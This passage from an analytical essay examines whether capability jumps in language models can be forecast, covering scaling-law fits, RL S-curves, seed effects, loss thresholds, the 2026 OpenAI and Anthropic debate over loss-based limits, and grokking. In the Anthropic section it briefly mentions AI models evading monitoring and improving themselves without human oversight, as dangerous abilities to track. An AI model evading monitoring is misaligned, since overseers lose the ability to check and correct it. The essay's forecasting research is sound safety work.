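The main test used four tasks on which larger models had already improved suddenly. The results therefore show how well the method predicts the timing of a real jump, but not how often it would predict a jump that never happens. Even at its best, the method predicted ahead by less than a year's growth in compute at the recent pace. That is far less than the thousandfold increase in compute over which OpenAI reported predicting abilities that had already begun to improve.

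### Putting different models on the same scale

A developer usually releases only a few sizes of each model, too few to trace a steep curve. Including other developers' models adds data points, but some model families get more ability out of the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this difference by building a common scale from test scores.

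They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, reduced these to three axes. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. The other two emphasised reasoning and programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

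Ruan and colleagues then used two relations:

S = θ × log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + a)))

S is a model's position on the three axes, and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν relate compute to ability within one model family. The constants β and a are specific to the task being predicted and are the same for every family.

For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second relation to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They used it to predict the scores of 30 larger models, including a Llama 2 model with ten times that compute. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. For three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of the original because too many models below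 the original limit already had nearly perfect scores.

The predicted curves followed the larger models' scores closely, with a much lower mean squared error than predictions from compute alone. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In another test, the same approach used weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks.

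These are some of the best results in the field, but they are not quite forecasts of a jump from models that do not yet show it. Some of the models used to fit the curve were already above chance, so the curve had started to rise. Ruan and colleagues also needed Llama 3.1 405B's scores on the standard benchmarks to predict how well it would unscramble words, and nobody could measure those scores until the model existed. A forecaster working before training would first have to estimate them from compute, which adds another source of error.

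Forecasts from the low end of an S-curve are also very sensitive to noise. Suppose one model, trained with 10²² operations, answers 2 questions out of 100 correctly, and another, trained with 3.2 × 10²² operations, answers 5 correctly. An S-curve through these points reaches 50% at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the second model had answered one fewer question correctly, the curve would reach 50% at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly five times as many. Ruan and colleagues reduced this problem by using dozens of models, and PassUntil reduces it by taking more samples.

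A related approach is to find easier tasks on which small models' scores correlate with later success at a hard task. Berti and colleagues report that a 2024 study of such proxy tasks found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable.

### S-curves in reinforcement learning

Since reinforcement learning now produces many of the abilities that matter for safety, forecasts of pretrained models alone are not enough. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-curve to the share of problems a model solves, R, as reinforcement learning continues:

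R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has been reached, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) closely matched the model's scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For the larger Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. Judging from three repeated runs, the margin of error for the ceiling, the score at which the curve levels off, is about 0.02.

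However, most of the fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early results made them less stable. The method therefore predicts how far an improvement will go once it has begun, not when it will begin. The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Higher numerical precision in one layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so a correct forecast for one recipe can underestimate what the same model could learn with another.

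*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a newer test, found a similar range for reliable extrapolation. In mathematics, extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute, but it was less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the data almost perfectly. Their predictions must diverge far enough ahead, because only the S-curve levels off.

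### Irregular trends

All these methods assume that the trend continues. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often tasks follow a regular trend. They looked for a straight-line relation between the score and a simple transformation of pretraining loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study, and found one on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, changed direction, fell as models improved, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

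This doesn't mean the methods above would fail on 61% of tasks. Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but Ruan and colleagues fit S-curves. Some irregularity also came from the experiments. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models only because their losses were too similar.

Still, the same task can behave differently after apparently minor changes. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction as models improved in one study but followed a regular trend in another, which used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. CommonsenseQA is also one of the four tasks on which Snell and colleagues tested their method. A forecaster would need to know in advance which conditions produce the regular trend.

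A small model may perform poorly because its training settings, such as the learning rate, were badly chosen. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. They needed 256 for an accurate one. Even with good settings, extrapolation compounds small errors.

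If a forecast predicts loss from compute and then ability from loss, any error in the first step carries into the second. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a loss forecast, frozen in August 2026, for a large training run by Marin, an open language model project. Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast missed the loss by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.058 for the project's own scaling law. Both averages are below Snell and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1. But the last measurement came less than 15% of the way through training, shortly before the run crashed. The forecast's 90% interval for the loss at the end of training was 1.85 to 2.46, about six times as wide as that tolerance.

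Post-training adds to the uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that post-training often brings out abilities a base model already has, so models trained with similar compute can perform very differently. A forecast may correctly predict a base model's score before post-training and still miss what a developer can get the model to do afterward.

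### Different seeds, different jumps

Zhao and colleagues found that their small addition models succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, and they saw the same pattern when they retrained parts of a larger language model. They took a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training it on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

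When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all scored around 25% or better. All runs of a version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with only 10%. Much of this jump came from learning the answer format, although the models still had to combine it with knowledge to score well.

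The split also appeared in the loss on the exam answers, but the models' overall training loss varied smoothly across seeds. Two runs can therefore have similar overall training loss, which Snell and colleagues used to measure scale, even though only one has gained the ability.

Chance affects models trained from scratch too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined ten runs at each of five sizes in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten runs at both 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average.

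Training a small model several times can still miss an ability. If a tenth of small models would learn a task, three runs will all fail 73% of the time. Large developers can rarely afford to repeat their biggest run, so even an accurate probability of success might leave them unsure whether their one model will learn the task.

More information becomes available once training starts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed. When a particular internal component formed in a model predicted when that model would learn to continue repeated patterns, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. Researchers can make this kind of forecast only if they know which component forms before the ability.

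### Whether the forecasts needed a phase transition

The successful forecasts relied on smooth trends. Hu and colleagues extrapolated from a small success rate. Ruan and colleagues fitted S-curves, as did Khatri and colleagues. None of these forecasts required a singularity or a system that grows without limit.

Snell and colleagues' formula has a sharp corner at the loss where accuracy starts to rise. It resembles the corner in the theory of linear attention, where the gap between new and familiar tasks reaches zero. But they chose this shape because it marks a clear starting point, and they note that earlier researchers had modelled scores well with a smooth exponential curve. Scores near chance are noisy, which makes a corner hard to distinguish from a gentle bend. The experiment also had no measure of system size, so it could not show whether the bend sharpens as system size grows.

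A strict transition could make some of these methods less useful. If an ability stayed at exactly zero below its threshold, as the density of the infinite cluster does in percolation, PassUntil would have no successes to extrapolate from. A finite model might show a slight trace of the coming transition, but using that trace to make a forecast would require the kind of theory that makes finite-size scaling work.

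*Phase-Transitional Scaling* makes the most direct use of physics. It gives each ability a threshold and a sharpness, and links them to percolation and two other physical theories. Across 12 abilities, an S-curve fitted better in 47 of 48 comparisons. Data complexity explained 89% of the variation in the threshold, and training dynamics explained 76% of the variation in sharpness. Predictions on new data were four times as accurate as those from power laws.

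The link between the threshold and data complexity might let a forecaster estimate a threshold before any model reaches it. But an S-curve is smooth, so a good fit is not evidence of a strict transition. Power laws are also an easy baseline to beat when scores rise steeply and then level off. The paper reports that curves from different model designs collapse onto a single curve that explains 94% of the variation. That would be strong evidence if theory had fixed the rescaling in advance, but if each curve has its own fitted threshold and sharpness, ordinary S-curves would collapse in the same way.

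Premise 3 therefore has some empirical support that does not depend on premise 2. Researchers have predicted some jumps from weaker models. When few or none of those models showed the ability, the predictions usually covered a factor of about two to four in compute. The evidence comes mostly from small models and familiar benchmarks.

### Abilities that nobody has a test for

All of these methods require a task that someone has already defined. PassUntil needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Tracking log-probabilities requires a specific output. Finetuning takes hundreds of solved examples, and observational scaling laws need scores from many models.

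To forecast when models will be able to find software vulnerabilities, researchers could plant flaws in programs, check automatically whether a model finds them, and finetune weaker models on solved cases. A full test of whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon would itself be dangerous, so researchers have to use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. A forecast of performance on the substitute is useful only if that performance tracks the real ability. Researchers who finetuned a model on realistic examples would also be deliberately making it better at the dangerous task.

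Tests can miss an ability even when the task is familiar. Before users discovered step-by-step prompting, forecasts of arithmetic scores based on direct answers would have been too low. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted the gains larger models would get from step-by-step prompting, but only after other researchers had discovered the technique and scores from weaker models were available to fit. Snell and colleagues note that finetuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

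Forecasters may miss some dangerous abilities because nobody has thought to test for them. Ruan and colleagues' axis of general ability can show that models are improving across many tasks at once, but locating a jump on that axis requires scores on a task that measures the ability in question. Without those scores, forecasters have no curve to extend, even if the ability grows regularly.

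## Choosing the variable that indexes the jump

Researchers have plotted capability jumps against different variables. Wei and colleagues used compute, Hu and colleagues used parameters, Snell and colleagues used pretraining loss, and Lubana and colleagues used training steps. According to premise 4, each critical point stays at a fixed value of some trackable variable. If that value moves whenever developers change how they train, a forecast that was right for one model can be wrong for the next.

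### Compute, data and steps within one run

Within a single standard training run, compute, data and steps all measure how far the run has gone. Each step uses a fixed number of tokens, the batch size b, so after S steps the model has read D = b × S tokens. The number of parameters N does not change during the run, and the approximation C ≈ 6ND therefore becomes:

C ≈ 6 × N × b × S

All three quantities rise in proportion, and anyone who knows one of them can work out the others.

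In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. Each step used 4,224 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 8.65 million tokens. The run therefore took about 347,000 steps and 1.1 × 10²³ operations, over 8 days on 1,024 chips. If an ability had appeared halfway through, the researchers could correctly have placed the jump at 1.5 trillion tokens, step 173,000, 5.4 × 10²² operations or the end of the fourth day.

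They stop agreeing as soon as someone compares different runs. Du and colleagues also trained a smaller and a larger model, and their settings give the following totals:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Steps | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2.8 million | 1,090,000 | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 6 billion | 3 trillion | 8.7 million | 347,000 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
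| 32 billion | 2.5 trillion | 18.1 million | 138,000 | 4.8 × 10²³ |

Training steps are a poor index for comparing models. The largest model used about 18 times as much compute as the smallest, but about an eighth as many steps. Step 100,000 comes 9% of the way through the smallest model's run and 72% of the way through the largest model's. A developer can also halve the number of steps by doubling the batch size.

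Even two models of the same size that have read the same number of tokens can differ. Developers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. A model whose run was planned for 500 billion tokens will therefore usually have a lower loss than a checkpoint taken 500 billion tokens into a 3-trillion-token run, which has not reached that stage. If a developer repeats documents, steps and compute keep rising although the model sees no new text.

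### A critical point in several variables

A developer with a fixed budget of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. A common scaling law treats the two separately:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text. Suppose that an ability appears when the loss reaches 2.2, and take the illustrative values L∞ = 1.7, A = B = 400, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Each row of the table then describes a model that just reaches the threshold:

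| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 9.9 × 10²¹ |
| 3 billion | 240 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| 10 billion | 92 billion | 5.5 × 10²¹ |
| 100 billion | 41 billion | 2.5 × 10²² |

The compute at the jump varies almost sixfold, and the amount of training text varies by a factor of 40. With these values, a model would never gain the ability if it had fewer than about 350 million parameters, however much text it was trained on, or if it was trained on fewer than about 23 billion tokens, whatever its size.

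The critical point in this example is a curve on a graph of parameters against tokens. "The ability appears at 10 billion parameters" is true only for models trained on 92 billion tokens. Data quality, training algorithms and post-training add further dimensions, which turn the curve into a surface, so a single number is correct only with every other variable held fixed. Water's boiling point is likewise 100 °C only at a particular pressure. A physicist has to report only that pressure along with the temperature, but a forecaster would have to report a whole training recipe.

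Training recipes change quickly. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, scored higher than GPT-3 on MMLU's exam questions with less compute and about a thirteenth of the parameters. They attribute the difference to more training tokens and better text filtering. A forecaster who had estimated a critical size for MMLU from the GPT-3 family would have expected LLaMA-13B to fail.

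Effective compute is meant to correct for such gains by multiplying the number of operations by the training method's efficiency relative to an older method. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, a run of 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations counts as about 10²⁷, and a critical point at 10²⁷ stays where it was. The correction requires an estimate of the multiplier, and developers rarely publish what an outsider would need to make one. It also assumes that the new method helps every ability equally. A method that mainly improves the handling of long documents might make only the abilities that depend on it appear with fewer operations.

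### Abilities that appear at a threshold of loss

Pretraining loss avoids much of this bookkeeping because more parameters, more text and better algorithms all lower it. The four models in the table above differ in size and amount of text but have the same loss, 2.2. This leaves open whether they would also have the same abilities.

Du and colleagues tested this with their three models, which learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text and used the same tokenizer. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and gave each one 12 sets of questions. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese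 translation of GSM8K.

The three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on different curves for most tasks when plotted against compute. Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. Models with the same final loss again had about the same scores, regardless of size. All 28 scored close to chance on the four late tasks.

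These results led the researchers to redefine emergent abilities as those that are absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. When the loss L is at or above a threshold η, performance is at chance. When L is below η, performance exceeds chance by f(L), a function that grows as the loss falls.

A threshold of loss can be converted into a model size. For a fixed number of training tokens, Du and colleagues use the scaling law L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

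N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

- η is the loss at which the ability appears.
- L∞ is the loss that a model of unlimited size would reach with this amount of text.
- N₀ is a fitted constant, the model size at which the loss would be exactly 1 above L∞.
- α is the exponent that describes how quickly larger models reduce the loss.

With illustrative values of L∞ = 1.8, N₀ = 100 million and α = 0.3, a threshold of 2.2 leaves a gap of 0.4, and 0.4^(−1/0.3) is about 21. The ability would therefore appear at about 2.1 billion parameters. The answer is very sensitive to the threshold:

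| Threshold η | Gap above L∞ | Model size at the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 billion |
| 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 billion |
| 2.1 | 0.3 | 5.5 billion |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 21 billion |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 215 billion |

Lowering the loss threshold from 2.3 to 2.2 doubles the required model size, but lowering it from 2.0 to 1.9 multiplies the size by ten. An error in the estimate of L∞ has the same effect, because the formula uses only the gap between the threshold and L∞. The conversion is therefore least reliable for abilities that appear close to the lowest loss a model can reach. If the threshold is below L∞, no model trained on that amount of text would gain the ability.

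Loss had already done well as an index in earlier work. Xia and colleagues studied Meta's OPT models and, according to Du and colleagues, claimed that perplexity strongly predicts how well a model learns from examples in its prompt. The claim covers a wide range of sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but only one model family. Xia and colleagues also found that the perplexity of the correct options improved smoothly on almost all of the BIG-Bench tasks they tested, which seems to rule out thresholds. Du and colleagues reply that the perplexity of the incorrect options improved too, and that the two perplexities diverged only at the end of training. The same pattern appears in Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice data.

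### What can move a loss threshold

A loss of 2.2 has no meaning on its own, because loss is an average per token and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose one tokenizer's tokens average four characters and another's average five. A model with a loss of 2.2 per token under the first has a loss of 0.55 per character. An equally good model using the second would have a loss of 2.75 per token and would seem far short of the threshold. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a public set of texts, with a correction for vocabulary size.

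The mixture of training text is harder to correct for. A model's chance of giving a particular answer depends on its loss on that answer, but pretraining loss is an average over all the training text. That average can stand in for the loss on chemistry questions, for example, only as long as the two fall together. If a developer doubles the share of chemistry papers, the model may learn chemistry at a higher average loss than before. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who found that low perplexity does not always go with good in-context learning when the training text changes. Du and colleagues also cite researchers who found that models with different designs can have the same pretraining loss but perform differently after finetuning.

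Du and colleagues trained models that all had nearly the same design. They did not test models that send each token through only part of the network, or training with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Results from two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, mostly support the claim that loss predicts scores, but they do not test the thresholds. Even the largest Pythia model fails to beat chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's scores on those tests during training were not available.

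The shared value of 2.2 is also less striking than it would be if the four tests were unrelated, because one is a translation of another and the remaining two are both multiple-choice exams.

The difficulty of the test also affects when a jump appears. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on sequences of lists of numbers, with each sequence generated by its own hidden rule. A prompt contained pieces of one or more sequences, and labels marked which sequence each piece belonged to. The model then saw a label and had to resume the matching sequence. It gained this ability abruptly. The jump came after about 15 million training examples when the prompt held one sequence and about 25 million when it held five. At 512 examples per step, those are about steps 29,000 and 49,000.

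When the model could also see the first list after the label, it learned to predict the following lists much earlier. Daniels and colleagues found the same order in checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model. On a translation task, it learned to continue a correct answer before it learned to begin one. "Recall" and "translation" therefore have no single critical point on any index until someone specifies the test.

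### OpenAI's proposal

Research papers had already discussed indexing abilities by loss. In November 2026, Pachocki brought the idea into a debate between the leading developers by publishing OpenAI's losses and proposing common limits based partly on loss.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a program can give short codes to the tokens to which the model assigns high probability. A loss of L corresponds to about L/ln 2 bits per token. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from training a better compressor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques apply that intelligence to particular uses. If he is right, progress in compression should be a good guide to which abilities are within reach.

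Pachocki's figures for past models, and his expectation for future ones, translate as follows:

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Strong mathematics | near 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Further transformative abilities (expected) | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

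The probabilities are geometric averages. These losses are much lower than Du and colleagues' 2.2 because OpenAI used different text and a different tokenizer, so 0.76 and 2.2 are not on the same scale.

On OpenAI's scale, the step from strong mathematics to the next expected abilities is 0.06 to 0.08, about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Setting a common limit on loss requires only a value above which the dangerous abilities are unlikely because prediction is weaker, not a full theory of critical points.

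The proposal had support outside OpenAI. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. Another commentator, whom Mowshowitz identifies with METR, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute. The commentator's reason was that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would account for those gains, unlike a limit on operations.

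Raschka was struck by how well log-perplexity still correlates with perceived performance, although it measures token prediction rather than success at tasks. He also wanted to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so outsiders cannot use the graph to work out how much compute a loss of 0.70 would take.

Mowshowitz reports a concern that the measurements may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

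The graph also contains evidence against using loss alone, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses even though they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. His one exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model.

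### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also shared Pachocki's aim of pacing development, particularly to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the comparison in numbers. The index in the last column, AECI, measures a model's overall capability:

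| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measured its models' losses on its own code, so only the slopes of the Claude and OpenAI loss curves are comparable, not the losses themselves.

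Among OpenAI's models, the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028, fourteen times as much, but the index rose by only 10 points. If some dangerous ability appeared when the index reached 140, o1 would have it at a loss of 0.904, and GPT-4.5 would lack it at a lower loss of 0.876. A regulator who allowed training down to a loss of 0.90 would therefore have permitted o1 and stopped GPT-4.5.

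The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change a model's measured loss through how they set up training or format the evaluation. The AI researcher Vladimir Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns probability zero to some of the tokens in any ordinary text, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss is infinite however capable it is. A company would be unlikely to try something so obvious, but subtler changes might keep a model's measured loss above a limit while its abilities kept growing.

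The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. This shift could also make forecasts less reliable, because a critical loss estimated while developers can pretrain freely may no longer hold once a limit makes post-training the only way to improve capabilities.

As an alternative, Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and continue to support outside evaluators who audit developers' work. According to oaoage, he calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and writes that there is not yet a solid science of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

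Such measures are closer than loss to the abilities that people worry about. A model that evades monitoring in tests gives direct evidence of a dangerous ability, whatever its loss. But they are harder to know in advance, like the benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues relied on. The candidates for an index differ in when a developer knows their value and in what can shift a critical point stated in them:

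| Index variable | When a developer knows it | What can shift the critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Before the run | Batch size, model size and everything below |
| Tokens | Before the run | Model size, data quality, repetition, algorithms, post-training |
| Compute | Before the run | Split between parameters and text, data quality, algorithms, post-training |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast before the run, measured during it | Test text, tokenizer, training mixture, post-training |
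| Capability index | After post-training | Choice of tests, prompting and tools |

The variables that are easiest to know early have the critical values that vary most. Loss is a compromise between being easy to know early and having a stable critical value, which explains much of its appeal to both Pachocki and Kaplan.

### How fast abilities grow at a fixed loss

Kaplan's comparisons show that post-training can shift a loss threshold, but a handful of models cannot show how quickly this usually happens. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated the rate from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one he measured the log-perplexity of the base model, corrected for its tokenizer, and looked up its score on the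 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. He then fitted a straight-line relation:

score = a − k × L + c × t

Here L is the base model's log-perplexity and t is the release date of the finished model. The constant k is how much the score rises when L falls, and c is the yearly gain at a fixed L. The fit accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models, whose losses could fall, gained 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval of 35% to 75%. So if developers had stopped improving their base models, open-weight models would have improved about half as fast.

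The same equation implies that if an ability appears at a certain score, its critical loss rises by c/k each year. Ivanov does not report k in his summary of the results, but if it were 100 points per unit of loss, then with c at 6.9 the critical loss would rise by about 0.07 a year. An ability that first appeared in models with a loss of 0.70 would appear a year later in models with a loss of 0.77. That difference is nearly the whole gap between strong mathematics and the next abilities on Pachocki's scale.

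Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous set, all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference. This partly answers another criticism of OpenAI's graph, that recent models train more heavily on code and so look better on a code test. The result was less stable when he used models from only one company, although 52% stayed within the margins of error.

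The release date in the formula stands in for everything besides loss that improved over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning and the use of more computation when answering. The estimate therefore cannot show which of these matters most, or whether the trend will last. Ivanov is unsure that the trend holds for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity left those companies no way to improve their models except through such changes. They would probably then invest more in post-training than the makers of these 19 models did, and abilities at a fixed loss might grow faster.

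If the estimate carries over, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, which Ivanov points out might still be worthwhile. Forecasters therefore need to give a date with any critical loss and describe the accompanying post-training.

### Predicting the index and predicting the critical value

Yudkowsky said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. This is a different problem from Kaplan's. Even if post-training never changed and every company measured loss on the same test text, a forecaster would still need to know the loss at which each ability appears.

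Scaling laws predict the index, which here is loss. A developer can use them to predict that the next model will probably reach a loss of, say, 0.72, but not what a model with that loss can do. Similarly, an engineer can predict a furnace's temperature minute by minute without knowing when an unfamiliar alloy inside it will melt. The acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured in OpenAI's loss changes how soon models reach a given loss, but not which abilities come with it.

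Du and colleagues found a good index, but they read the loss threshold of 2.2 from models that had already crossed it. They write that nobody can predict abilities that appear at such a threshold merely by extrapolating from models with higher loss, since those models all score at chance. They also don't claim that further thresholds must exist at lower losses.

A theory can also give a critical value for a variable that is hard to measure. Lubana and colleagues' percolation theory gives a critical number of links for their artificial language, but nobody can easily count the links a model has learned.

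Yudkowsky's claim is slightly too strong if it covers all abilities and all measurements of loss. Snell and colleagues forecast the loss at which abilities would appear on four benchmarks, but those jumps had already happened, and the forecasts were allowed an error of 0.1. On OpenAI's scale, where the numbers are smaller, an error of 0.1 would be larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 (0.76) and GPT-4 (0.68). A method would have to be considerably more precise to predict that an ability would appear between those two models.

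Pachocki's expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast on this index, published before the event. But it covers a broad class of abilities, and a developer who wanted to know when a model could find serious software vulnerabilities without help would need a value for that specific ability.

Premise 4 is therefore plausible within narrow conditions. Loss thresholds appear to hold across a wide range of model sizes when the models have similar designs, the same training text and the same post-training. When those conditions change, the thresholds move, and most of the changes developers make on purpose cause an ability to appear earlier. Better data and algorithms reduce the compute at which it appears, and better post-training raises the loss at which it appears. A forecaster who relies on last year's critical value will therefore tend to expect the jump too late. It is safer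 to treat such a value as the latest point at which the ability should appear, and to estimate it again whenever the model design, data or training methods change.

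## Jumps during a single training run and their warning signs

Training steps are a poor basis for comparing models, but they matter to a developer whose run is already under way. By then the model's size, data and training method are fixed, and the developer wants to know when in the run a jump will come. Researchers have studied such jumps most closely in grokking, where a model memorises its training data and only later learns to generalise. Bi and colleagues examined this delay with clock arithmetic.

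### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of operations such as modular addition. Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, and its table has 97 × 97, or 9,409, entries. The researchers trained the network on some entries and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network wasn't told that 5 comes after 4.

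In their most dramatic example, a network learned modular division from half the entries in the table. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other entries barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1 million. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay depends on the amount of training data. With a large training set, accuracy on training examples and new examples rises almost together, but the delay grows quickly as the set shrinks. Power and colleagues trained networks on part of a table of ways to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the table's entries from it raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the training set from 30% to 25% of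 the table would make the jump take five to eight times as long to arrive. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

### Why the critical amount of data does not date the jump

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, calculated the minimum amount of data for a simple network that learns ordinary addition. The network gives each number a position, adds the positions of the two numbers in a sum, and passes the result to a second part that names the answer. If two sums in the training set have the same answer, training tends to make their combined positions equal. For the numbers 0 to 3, with E₀ to E₃ as their positions, four training sums are enough to produce a regular pattern:

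- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same answer, so E₀ + E₂ = E₁ + E₁. The step from E₁ to E₂ therefore equals the step from E₀ to E₁.
- 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 have the same answer, so E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂. The step from E₂ to E₃ therefore equals the same step.

The four positions are now evenly spaced. If the network also learns that 2 + 2 is 4, it can work out 1 + 3 without having seen it, because both pairs have the same combined position. With too few training sums, many uneven arrangements fit the examples equally well, and training doesn't favor the even one.

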